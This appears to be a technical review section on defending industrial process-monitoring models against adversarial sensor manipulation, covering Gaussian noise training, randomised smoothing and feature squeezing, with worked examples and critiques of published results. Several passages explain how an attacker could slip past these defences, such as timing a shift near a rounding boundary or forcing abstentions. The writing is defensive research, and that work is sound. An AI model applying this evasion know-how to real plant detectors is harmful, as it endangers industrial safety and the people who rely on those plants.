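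The test attacks were plain surges, not the gradient-based changes used in training, and no one tested the retrained detectors against changes computed to evade them. For the MLP, training with random changes of 4 to 13 kW worked about as well as training with gradient-based ones, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the surges themselves. Random changes were less effective for the LSTM, which still missed a 100 kW surge when it affected about 80% of the readings. An operator who knows what a physical attack would look like can use this approach to help a forecasting detector notice it, but would need to run a gradient attack on the finished detector to learn whether someone could hide the surge.

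## Gaussian data augmentation

In Gaussian data augmentation, the software copies each training window, adds a random number to every continuous reading, keeps the original diagnosis as the label and trains the model on the result. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, written N(0, σ²). When the data are standardised, σ, like ε, is measured in standard deviations of each sensor's readings. Unlike adversarial training, this method does not require running an attack during training.

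Adding noise to training data is an old way to improve ordinary accuracy. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples. Their objective has the form of adversarial training, but with an average over random changes n in place of the worst change:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} E_{n ~ N(0,σ²)} L(f_θ(x + n), y),

where E stands for an average. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a model in only a few directions around each sample, while noise covers many. Normally distributed noise should also make the model's confidence fall gradually with distance from the training data.

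Tests of Gaussian data augmentation on images with pixels scaled between 0 and 1 used ten noisy copies of each image. One white-box test increased the FGSM perturbation until the network's prediction changed. The noise-trained network withstood perturbations averaging 0.44 of the image's magnitude, compared with 0.20 for the undefended network and 0.23 for one trained on FGSM examples. In transfer attacks on CIFAR photographs, noise training raised accuracy against FGSM from 52% to 60%, but accuracy against DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner was about one percentage point lower than with no defence. All the white-box tests used versions of FGSM, so they are weak evidence about resistance to PGD.

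Training on ten noisy copies of each window plus the original takes about as much computation per epoch as ten-step adversarial training, although Zantedeschi and colleagues describe the defence as adding practically no computation. Generating the noise takes little computation, but the network has to train on eleven windows instead of one. Drawing one new noisy copy each time a window appears in a batch avoids this increase and makes it harder for the network to memorise particular copies.

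*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a Python library of attacks and defences that implements Gaussian data augmentation in a class called GaussianAugmentation. The class either appends noisy copies to a data set or adds noise to the existing samples. It doesn't require or change labels, so the user should check that every noisy copy has the right one. Plant data also need a step that restores the pump and valve states after the noise is added.

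### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Small noise has nearly the same effect on training as a penalty on the model's gradient. Take a soft sensor with output f(x), trained to minimise ½(f(x) − y)². Small noise n changes the output by about n · ∇f(x). The noise averages zero and has variance σ² in every input, so the average loss is

E[½(f(x + n) − y)²] ≈ ½(f(x) − y)² + (σ²/2) · ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second grows with the sensitivity of the model's output to its inputs. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits this result to Bishop (1995). A fuller derivation in *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) adds a term for the curvature of f, which vanishes when the model fits its training data closely. The approximation holds only for small σ (*Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization*, 2019).

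Zantedeschi and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss on handwritten digits. Training with Gaussian noise reduced its average length from 0.061 to 0.024. When they also capped the output of the network's units, the average length was 0.075, higher than with no defence, so the gradient is worth measuring after training.

For a linear score with weights w, the penalty from Gaussian noise is (σ²/2)‖w‖₂², whereas adversarial training with an L∞ budget subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin. The difference matters when a plant has duplicate instruments, such as two gauges that measure the same level. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between the gauges reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the L∞ penalty unchanged. Noise training therefore favours using both gauges, and an attacker who falsifies one can then move the score only half as far. A neural network may not behave this neatly,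 but the example suggests that noise could help against an attacker who controls few sensors.

### Choosing the noise for plant data

A single σ for all sensors has the same problem as a single ε. For the invented sensors used earlier, σ = 0.25 adds 10 mm of noise to the tank level, twice the gauge's stated accuracy of ±5 mm. It adds 0.05 °C to the reactor temperature, a tenth of the thermometer's accuracy, and 0.375 m³/h to the pump flow, more than seven times the flowmeter's accuracy. A sensible starting point is to set each sensor's noise in physical units, based on the instrument's accuracy or the attacker's budget, and then convert it to scaled units.

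The next choice is whether the noise should vary independently from one reading to the next. Real instruments also drift and have calibration offsets, which persist for many readings. A simple way to imitate this is

n_t = ρ · n_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) · z_t, with z_t drawn from N(0, σ²).

If the first value also comes from N(0, σ²), the standard deviation stays at σ throughout. The noise is independent when ρ = 0 and approaches a constant offset as ρ approaches 1.

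Suppose a fault raises the tank level by 8 mm, and a model detects it by averaging 32 readings and setting its limit halfway between the normal and faulty levels. Ignoring the level's other variation, noise of 10 mm has these effects:

| Noise over the window | Standard deviation of the average | Windows misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8 mm | 1% |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 27% |
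| Constant offset | 10 mm | 34% |

Independent noise mostly averages out, so it barely prepares the model for an attacker who adds a constant offset to the reading. Correlated noise does prepare it, but at this size it hides the fault. If the plant must detect an 8 mm fault from this gauge alone, correlated noise with a smaller σ, perhaps 2 or 3 mm, would be better. A larger σ may be acceptable if the window contains other evidence of the fault.

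Noise can also be independent or correlated between sensors. Jacobsen and colleagues note that data tend to lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the inputs, and that independent noise almost always moves a sample off it. In a plant, for example, the noisy level reading would no longer agree with the flow readings. They therefore project the noise onto the surface, which improved accuracy on new data for highly curved shapes such as a rolled-up sheet, but they did not test it against attacks. Projected noise penalises sensitivity only to changes along the surface, and an attacker who falsifies one gauge usually moves the window off it, so independent noise seems the better default for defence.

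Discrete variables such as pump states should get no Gaussian noise. If the attacker can falsify pump states, the software can instead switch a few of them at random in the training copies and adjust related readings to match.

### Signs that σ is too large

When the added noise is too strong, accuracy on unaltered windows usually drops first for the faults with the smallest effects. If accuracy on noisy training windows also stays low however long training runs, the noise has probably hidden the differences between diagnoses.

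High accuracy on noisy training windows but low accuracy on noisy validation windows suggests overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained a CIFAR network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but 77.5% on test images with the same noise. A model can also adapt too closely to one noise level, as the networks in *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) did. The larger networks in that paper made more errors on clean images and at other values of σ. In their main experiments, Ford and colleagues drew σ at random between zero and a maximum for each image, which keeps some nearly clean data in training.

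In a soft sensor, the problem appears as too weak a response to changes in the input. For a linear model with one standardised input, training with noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the slope by 1/(1 + σ²). The response is about 6% too weak at σ = 0.25 and half as strong as it should be at σ = 1. A plot of estimates against laboratory measurements would show high values estimated too low and low values too high.

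An anomaly detector should learn to predict or restore clean readings from noisy inputs. Too much noise increases its errors on normal data, and if an operator raises the alarm threshold to compensate, the detector will miss more attacks. Setting the threshold on noisy data also makes it too high.

### Random noise and worst-case changes

Training with noise lowers the average loss over random changes to the input, but an attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the 1,664-input linear example, FGSM moves the score by 41 times the standard deviation that random changes of the same size produce. To match the effect of an attack with ε = 0.03, the noise would need a σ of about 1.2, which is more than the sensors' entire normal variation. Setting σ equal to ε therefore protects the model much less than it appears to.

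Ford and colleagues studied how closely the two are related. For a linear model, the share μ of noisy copies that it misclassifies fixes the L2 distance d from the clean input to the nearest error:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a 1,664-number window at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.23 from the original window. A typical noisy copy is 4.1 away, so the nearest error can be about 18 times closer than the noisy copies.

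Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues compared the linear formula's predictions with the nearest errors that PGD could find. They tested ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR, and ordinary and noise-trained networks on ImageNet. Most images were close to the linear prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both increased noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had more effect on distance. The researchers concluded that training on noise moderately improves adversarial robustness.

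If any model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a window, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Poor accuracy in noise therefore implies vulnerability around noisy inputs. A model that is accurate in noise may still be vulnerable, because random copies may rarely land in a small region of errors close to the clean window. A noise test can reveal a weak model with little computation, but it can't show that a model is safe.

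Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier on Tennessee Eastman data with a direct penalty on its gradient, similar to the one that small noise creates. Under random changes of 0.09 standard deviations, it was 79% accurate, compared with 51% for the undefended version. Under PGD with the same budget, the penalty helped much less, and the accuracies were 43% and 40%. With a PGD budget of 0.03, they were 79% and 47%, so a defence that works well at one budget can lose nearly all its benefit at three times that budget.

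### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise when the model is in use. The software makes many noisy copies of the incoming window, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common diagnosis:

g(x) = the diagnosis c with the highest probability P(f(x + n) = c), where n ~ N(0, σ²).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than a certain L2 radius can alter the result of this vote. If the leading diagnosis has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the radius is

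R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof considers the classifier that an attacker would like best among all those with the same vote on the unaltered window. It turns out to be linear, with its boundary at right angles to the attack. A change of length d lowers its vote to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, a change of 0.20 lowers the vote from 90% to about 69%, and the leading diagnosis still wins. The vote reaches 50% at

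R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The guarantee makes no assumptions about the classifier's architecture, so it also applies to an anomaly detector that labels each window "alarm" or "no alarm". It guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. The useful measure is certified accuracy, the share of windows that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

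p will be low unless the classifier can recognise faults in noisy windows. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifier with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ, because ordinary training data contain almost nothing like the noisy copies.

A radius of 0.32 covers only a small change in each reading when it is divided among them. The last column uses the tank level's standard deviation of 40 mm.

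| What the attacker changes equally | Largest change per reading, in standard deviations | For the tank level |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,664 readings | 0.32/√1,664 = 0.008 | 0.3 mm |
| One sensor for 32 steps | 0.32/√32 = 0.057 | 2.3 mm |
| One reading at one step | 0.32 | 13 mm |

An attacker who can change every reading by up to ε = 0.03 can move the input by an L2 distance of up to 1.22. Certifying that distance with a 90% vote would require a σ of about 0.95, and few faults would remain visible in so much noise. Smoothing works much better against an attacker who controls one or two sensors. Zhuo and colleagues' one-variable attacks are a reason to report the certified radius for a single sensor, although those attacks may change the sensor's readings by far more than 0.057.

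The guarantee also depends on which sensors receive noise and whether the noise is correlated over time. If only three sensors are open to attack, adding noise to those three alone should help the classifier keep a high vote, but the guarantee then covers changes to those three only. Correlated noise strengthens the guarantee against slow changes. A rescaling of Cohen and colleagues' formula shows that, with the same σ and p, setting ρ = 0.9 raises the permitted constant shift on one sensor from 0.057 to 0.20 standard deviations. For a shift that alternates up and down at every step, the limit falls from 0.057 to 0.013. This is a good trade-off if a rate limit already excludes rapid alternation, provided the top class still gets 90% of the vote.

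The point at which the software adds the noise also matters. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) reports that different normalisation and preprocessing steps lead to valid but different guarantees. If plant data are normalised with fixed means and standard deviations, multiplying the radius by a sensor's standard deviation converts it into physical units. If the software instead recalculates the mean and standard deviation for every window, a false reading changes the scale of all the others, and this conversion no longer works.

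### The cost of the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from a finite number of runs. The formula needs a lower confidence limit for p, not the observed share. With 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence, about 93% of the runs must agree before the limit reaches 0.90. Even if every run agrees, the number of runs caps the radius:

| Model runs | Largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 | Constant shift of the tank level for 32 steps |
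|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 2.7 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 4.4 mm |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 5.7 mm |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 6.7 mm |

Cohen and colleagues ran the classifier on 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the most likely class, and on another 100,000 to estimate its probability. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Plant classifiers are much smaller, but it still makes sense to certify test recordings offline and use fewer noisy copies in operation.

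Diagnosis without certification needs only about 100 runs. If the vote is too close, the method abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. A plant therefore needs a rule for abstentions, because an attacker can flood operators with alarms if every abstention raises one, or avoid detection if abstentions are ignored.

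The guarantee often understates how robust a particular network is, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a tighter one based on how quickly the classifier's output can change. Even a tighter guarantee covers only additive changes of limited length, and an attacker in a plant may not be bound by that limit. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

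### Tests on industrial models

Evidence on noise training as a defence for plant models is limited. Pozdnyakov and colleagues' benchmark covers five defences and a combination of two, but not Gaussian augmentation. Noisy training examples helped the fuel-injection soft sensor only a little. Flatscher and colleagues used noise that was too small for a fair test, and Madabhushi and Dewri tested the detection of surges rather than resistance to small changes.

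The closest recent work on smoothing does not use multivariate plant recordings. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise with σ = 0.25 to selected features of network traffic and takes a vote over 20 noisy copies. Under transfer attacks with budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, the share of predictions that stayed correct was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the share counts only samples that the model classified correctly before the attack. The attacks came from a tree-based substitute model, so an attacker with access to the model itself might do better. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a classifier that identifies gases from laser measurements.

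Training with Gaussian noise failed to protect two anomaly detectors for factory inspection photographs against PGD, though this result may not carry over to sensor data. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) trained both detectors with noise that reached more than ten times the attack's budget. Their average AUCs were 0.99 and 0.98 on unaltered photographs but fell to 0.005 and 0.03 under PGD, which means the attack almost completely reversed their ranking of normal and defective products.

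## Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing rounds or smooths a model's inputs. This may destroy a small adversarial change, while a real fault usually causes a change large enough to survive. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed the method in *Feature Squeezing*, arguing that inputs often carry far more detail than the task needs and that attackers can exploit the excess. Squeezing takes almost no computation and doesn't alter the model, which is convenient for a plant that can't easily replace its model.

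### Squeezed inputs and compared predictions

The simplest use of squeezing is preprocessing. The model reads the squeezed window s(x) instead of the original window x, and the operator gets the diagnosis from g(s(x)), where g is the function that gives the model's probabilities for the possible diagnoses.

The other use is detection. The software runs the model on both versions of the window and measures how far the predictions disagree:

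score(x) = ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁ = Σⱼ |g(x)ⱼ − g(s(x))ⱼ|.

The score runs from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when the model assigns 100% probability to a different diagnosis for each window. Suppose the model gives the raw window a 90% probability of normal operation and 10% of a fault, and gives the squeezed window 30% and 70%. Each probability differs by 0.6, so the score is 1.2. If the alarm threshold is 0.8, the software reports a possible attack.

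Different squeezers remove different changes, so a detector can use several and keep the largest disagreement:

joint score(x) = max(score₁(x), score₂(x), …).

Preprocessing always produces a diagnosis, but the operator doesn't learn of the attack, and any loss of accuracy affects every window. Detection doesn't change the original diagnosis, but it adds false alarms, and after a true alarm the operator still has to work out what the plant is doing.

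The formulas need small changes for models that do not output diagnoses. For a soft sensor, the score can be the difference between the two estimates in physical units. An attack on an anomaly detector lowers the error on the raw window, so a suitable score is the error on the squeezed window minus the error on the raw one.

### Results on images

The original tests used two main squeezers. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to fewer levels, and median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small block around it. The researchers ran up to eleven versions of standard attacks on 100 images from each data set, but did not adapt the attacks to the squeezing.

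| Images | Squeezer | Accuracy under attack, unsqueezed | Accuracy under attack, squeezed | Clean accuracy, unsqueezed | Clean accuracy, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2 levels | 13% | 63% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR photographs | 16 levels | 2% | 45% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR photographs | Median, 2×2 | 2% | 77% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 16 levels | 3% | 52% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
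| ImageNet photographs | Median, 2×2 | 3% | 68% | 69.7% | 65.4% |

Median smoothing worked best against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, because one altered pixel barely changes the median of its neighbourhood. Rounding did little against those attacks, since a large change remains large after rounding.

As a detector, the best combination of squeezers caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR and 86% on ImageNet. The CIFAR figure is an average across attacks, and the detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples. The researchers suspected that it missed more of these because the two attacks make larger changes than the others. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. BIM's average L2 change was 0.37, smaller than the 0.45 or more of the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attacks, which the detector almost always caught. The cause is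 therefore unclear. The low detection rate for BIM matters for a plant because BIM is nearly the same as PGD, the main test attack.

Squeezing also combined well with adversarial training on MNIST. At ε = 0.4, a model trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 was 15% accurate, an ordinary model with two-level rounding was 88% accurate, and the two defences together reached 94%. MNIST suits rounding, however, because its digits are nearly pure black and white, and a change of 0.4 can't push a pixel at 0 or 1 past the midpoint.

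*Feature Squeezing* advises against relying on a single squeezer. If each pixel is rounded to 0 or 1, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 and so choose the squeezed image freely, although the picture looks uniformly grey before squeezing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that median smoothing alone also did not force an attacker who knew about the defence to make larger changes.

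### Rounding readings to a grid

For sensor data, bit-depth reduction becomes rounding to a grid, which is also one of the defences in Pozdnyakov and colleagues' benchmark. A grid of K levels from a to b has the step

Δ = (b − a) / (K − 1),

and rounds a reading x to

q(x) = a + Δ · round((x − a) / Δ).

With a = 0, b = 1 and K = 2ⁱ, this is the formula for reducing a pixel to i bits. For standardised readings, 32 levels from −4 to +4 give a step of 8/31, or 0.258 standard deviations. For the invented tank level, which has a standard deviation of 40 mm, the step is 10.3 mm.

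A shift of 0.06 is less than a quarter of this step, so it seems that rounding should remove it. For most readings it does. But if the readings fall evenly within the cells of the grid, 0.06/0.258 = 23% of them are close enough to a boundary to cross it, and each of those moves by a full step. The average shift is

0.23 × 0.258 = 0.06,

the same as before rounding.

In the linear example with 1,664 weights of ±0.01, an aligned shift of 0.06 moves the score by 1,664 × 0.01 × 0.06, or about 1.00. After rounding, about 387 readings jump by 0.258 and the other 1,277 don't change. The score moves by 387 × 0.01 × 0.258, again about 1.00, so the attack is as strong as it was without the defence. The number of jumps depends on where the readings lie, but if their positions are independent, the total has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

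Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or about 0.075 per reading. Over the whole window, these errors shift the linear score by about 0.03 in a random direction. A DeepFool example stops just past the decision boundary, so this shift would return it to the correct side about half the time. An attack that continues 0.06 further still succeeds about 98% of the time. Squeezing can therefore look strong against attacks that search for the smallest change but fail against PGD with its full budget.

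The reading from a slow sensor, such as a tank level, may barely change during a window, so all 32 readings can lie in one cell. A constant shift of 0.06 then has no effect in about 77% of windows, but in the other 23% it moves all 32 readings by 0.258. An attacker who can choose when to act could wait until the level is near a boundary.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain that rounding works only when the values form well-separated clusters and the rounding boundaries fall in the gaps. If no clean reading lies within ε of a boundary, no change smaller than ε can alter a rounded value. MNIST pixels nearly meet this condition. But when readings are evenly spread and the rounding step is 0.258, 47% of them lie within ε = 0.06 of a boundary.

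Chen and colleagues also tried placing the rounding levels where the data were densest, but this still gave poor results on CIFAR against an attacker who knew about the rounding. Accuracy on clean data requires narrow cells, but narrow cells put more values near a boundary. In a plant, pump states form separate clusters, while tank levels, temperatures and flows mostly don't.

### Choosing the grid width

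The table compares four grids, each spanning −4 to +4 standard deviations. The last column assumes a steady, noise-free tank level that is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell.

| Levels | Step, in standard deviations | Step for the tank level | Readings that a shift of 0.06 moves | Chance that an 8 mm rise leaves the rounded level unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.14 | 45.7 mm | 5% | 82.5% |
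| 16 | 0.53 | 21.3 mm | 11% | 62.5% |
| 32 | 0.26 | 10.3 mm | 23% | 22.5% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 5.1 mm | 47% | 0% |

The average shift is 0.06 in every row. A wider grid only concentrates the attack in fewer readings, while it hides more small faults.

The instrument's accuracy is a sensible starting point for choosing the step size. For a gauge that is accurate to ±5 mm, a step of about 10 mm discards little that the gauge could measure reliably. A single step of 0.258 standard deviations, like a single σ, doesn't suit every sensor, because it is much finer than the hypothetical thermometer's accuracy and much coarser than the flowmeter's.

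The range of the grid also matters. Pixel values have fixed limits, but a sensor reading can go well beyond four standard deviations during a serious fault. If the software clips readings at ±4, a level that is still rising past that point appears constant. Extending the grid avoids this, but clipping limits what an attacker can gain from a single wildly false reading.

### Filters over time

An image filter smooths over neighbouring pixels. The equivalent for a sensor smooths over neighbouring readings in time:

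m_t = median(x_{t−w+1}, …, x_t),

where w is the filter length. With w = 5, one or two false readings can't take the median outside the range of the true ones, but three can.

Neither a median filter nor a moving average removes a constant offset. If the threat model limits how fast the false readings can change, it already excludes many of the attacks that these filters would remove.

A median filter is better than an averaging filter against isolated spikes, but worse against rapid alternation. Suppose the true level is steady and the attacker alternately adds and subtracts 4 mm. A three-reading average cuts the swing to about ±1.3 mm. A three-reading median doesn't reduce it at all, because two of the three readings are always shifted in the same direction. A median over any odd number of readings fails for the same reason, since most of them are always shifted the same way.

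Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested smoothing and rounding filters on neural networks that control a simulated moon lander from eight inputs and a simulated car from 25. A three-step moving average consistently did well, a five-step median was weaker, and rounding to 16 levels did harm. The attacks used only the networks' gradients and did not account for the filters. The networks were not retrained on squeezed inputs, and with so few inputs, rounding errors are unlikely to cancel out. Because these tasks are game-like, the results support trying a moving average on plant data first, ahead of rounding, but don't show how well it would work there.

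Filters also delay the response. A median over the last w readings shows a sudden change (w − 1)/2 readings late. At Tennessee Eastman's three-minute sampling interval, a five-reading filter adds 6 minutes and an eleven-reading filter adds 15. At SWaT's one-second interval, the same filters add 2 and 5 seconds. The delay matters more for a soft sensor in a control loop than for a diagnosis that an operator reads.

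The software should filter the whole recording before cutting it into windows, so that the filter has real earlier readings to use at the start of each window. In offline tests, it should use only past readings, because a filter centred on each reading uses future values that a live system wouldn't have yet.

A learned filter can also use the relations between sensors. *Feature Squeezing* compares its detector with MagNet, which uses an autoencoder trained on clean images. At equal false-alarm rates, MagNet caught more successful attacks on MNIST (96% versus 79%) but fewer on CIFAR (50% versus 62%). *INTARG* (2026) describes a newer proposal that cleans power-system data with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before a classifier identifies the event. In a plant, a filter trained only on normal operation may also remove signs of a real fault from the data, so its training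 data should include faults.

### Slow and small faults

If a tank level rises by 1 mm an hour and the readings have no noise, rounding to a 10.3 mm grid could hide the drift for up to ten hours, and for about five on average. Gauge noise reduces this problem. If the readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 4 mm, they scatter over neighbouring grid levels, and the average of many rounded readings stays within about 0.2 mm of the true level, so a model that uses the whole window can still follow the drift. For the same reason, rounding does not remove a small constant attack.

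The order of the squeezers therefore matters. Averaging 11 readings cuts the noise from 4 mm to about 1.2 mm, but rounding afterwards can hide the drift again. Rounding before averaging preserves more of the drift.

The Tennessee Eastman faults are useful for testing feature squeezing. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) lists fault 13 as a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, and faults 8 and 10 as random variation in the composition and temperature of the feeds. Rounding could delay the detection of fault 13, while a long time filter could smooth away the variation that identifies faults 8 and 10. The paper leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15 because earlier researchers found no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. Low accuracy on those three is not necessarily due to squeezing, so the evaluator should compare each fault's accuracy with and without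 it.

Retraining the model on squeezed data can recover some of the lost accuracy. A model trained on raw readings has had no examples of a level that stays constant for many steps and then jumps by 10 mm, so it may classify the jump as a fault. Retraining trains it to classify such jumps as normal, but can't restore a difference that rounding has removed. Chen and colleagues give the example of two classes of one-pixel images, one with values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both into 1, so no classifier can tell them apart.

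If a detector compares a model's predictions on raw and squeezed windows, the model needs to work on both, so its training set should contain both. A model trained only on squeezed windows might give different predictions for the raw and squeezed versions of ordinary data, causing false alarms. An anomaly detector that takes squeezed inputs also needs a new alarm threshold, calculated from squeezed normal data.

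### Setting the detection threshold

The threshold for comparing predictions comes from clean data alone, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack to expect. The procedure is to:

1. choose an acceptable false-alarm rate;
2. run the finished detector on clean windows that played no part in training;
3. sort their joint scores from highest to lowest;
4. set the threshold so that no more than the chosen share of windows exceeds it.

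With 10,000 clean windows and a false-alarm target of 0.1%, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, which ten windows exceed. Because ten is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, even if the windows were independent. Overlapping windows share readings, so high scores come in runs and the uncertainty is greater. In *Feature Squeezing*, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on half of the clean ImageNet pictures produced 8.3% on the other half. The rate should therefore be checked on a separate clean recording.

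A false alarm rate that is acceptable for images may be too high for a control room. At 5%, a detector that checks a window every second raises 4,320 false alarms a day, and one that checks every three minutes raises 24. To get one false alarm a week, the two detectors would need rates of about 0.00017% and 0.03%. SWaT has only about seven days of normal operation, which is too little data to set a threshold reliably for the lower rate. A detector could instead raise an alarm only when the score stays high for, say, 30 consecutive windows, and clean data would show how often this happens without an attack. Such an alarm comes later, and an attacker who alters only a few windows could avoid it.

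For a fault classifier, the clean data used to set the detection threshold should include ordinary faults and set-point changes. The raw and squeezed predictions are most likely to differ when the model has low confidence, as it often does when a fault begins. If the defender sets the threshold using only data from steady operation, the detector may report ordinary faults as attacks.

A high threshold can also indicate that a squeezer is too coarse. On CIFAR, rounding to four levels changed the clean predictions so much that the threshold rose to 1.997 out of a possible 2, and the detector caught only 2% of successful attacks. In a joint detector, one coarse squeezer raises the threshold for all the others. Giving each squeezer its own threshold avoids this. With three squeezers, setting each threshold for a third of the target false-positive rate keeps the combined rate at or below the target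 on the data used to set the thresholds.

### A comparison on power-quality signals

In *Mitigating Targeted Universal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series Power Quality Disturbances Models* (2023), Khan, Mynuddin and colleagues compared feature squeezing with two other defences on electrical waveforms. Their network sorts signals into 17 classes, such as normal supply, a brief drop in voltage, or a spike. The data set contains 255,000 signals, each with 640 samples covering ten cycles of a 50 Hz supply. The undefended network was 99.26% accurate.

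The attack was universal, meaning it added one fixed perturbation to many different signals. The attacker knew the whole model and computed a perturbation to push signals from a source class into a target class. The researchers used the 14 class pairs on which the attack worked best, with three perturbation sizes.

The defences tested were adversarial training with FGSM examples, squeezing with a moving average, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities. The table gives the fooling rate averaged over the 14 pairs. The fooling rate is the share of signals that the attack pushed into the target class.

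| Perturbation | No defence | Adversarial training | Defensive distillation | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.8% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 15.7% |
| Medium | 46.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 33.2% |
| Large | 61.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 52.6% |

Feature squeezing was clearly the weakest defence. It removed about 40% of the successful attacks with small perturbations but only about 14% with large ones. Khan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training was best, although by these averages distillation was slightly better for medium perturbations and equal for large ones. Their stated average reductions for adversarial training (23.7, 31.0 and 43.0 percentage points) also don't match their results for the individual pairs, which average 20.0, 37.5 and 53.3.

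The effect of squeezing varied greatly between pairs. Small perturbations caused 23% of spikes to be misclassified as voltage rises without squeezing and none with it. But for eight of the 14 pairs, the fooling rate for large perturbations was identical to two decimal places with and without squeezing. A filter that alters the signals would normally change at least a few predictions, so squeezing may not have been active for those pairs.

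The paper doesn't give the length of the moving average or the clean accuracy after any of the defences. Both matter because smoothing can weaken spikes, which are one of the classes the network has to recognise. At 64 samples per cycle, a five-sample average lowers the 50 Hz wave by only about 1% but reduces a one-sample spike by 80%.

The paper also doesn't describe recomputing the perturbations for each defended model. Distillation's good results should therefore be treated with caution, especially as *Feature Squeezing* cites two earlier studies that defeated distillation. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a moving average gives little protection against large fixed perturbations, but it is weaker evidence of how the other two defences rank.

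### RobEns: squeezing with adversarial training

*RobEns* (Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail, 2024) combined feature squeezing with adversarial training for intrusion detection. The data describe network traffic, such as packet counts, connection times and protocols, not sensor readings. One of the three data sets, Edge-IIoT, comes from a network of industrial sensors, but even there the models take traffic features as input.

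One study tested feature squeezing with a support vector machine, logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and two combinations of these models. The squeezer rounded each feature to 32 levels. Of the four attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner were used as transfer attacks, while ZOO and HopSkipJump queried the target directly. ZOO estimates gradients from the model's output scores, and HopSkipJump uses only its final decisions. HopSkipJump was the most damaging, lowering the neural network's accuracy on Edge-IIoT from 99.9% to 0.2%, while the random forest still reached 72%.

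Squeezing alone worked better against ZOO and HopSkipJump than against the transfer attacks. This is probably because ZOO and HopSkipJump search for a point only just across the target model's decision boundary, where the small change from rounding can undo the attack. Transfer attacks follow the substitute model's boundary instead and may end up further past the target's. In most cases, the two combined models gained at most one or two percentage points from squeezing.

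Alkadi and colleagues report much larger gains when they added adversarial training, but their figures are hard to reconcile. The results section gives an average increase in robust accuracy of 70% to 100%, while the conclusion gives 30% to 100%. Neither range can be a gain in percentage points for every case, because the random forest already had 99.7% accuracy under ZOO on one data set.

Clean accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of its original value, but the neural network's fell from 84% to 79% on one data set and the random forest's fell from 99% to 90% on another. The random forest's drop is larger than the paper's reported worst case of "nearly 7%".

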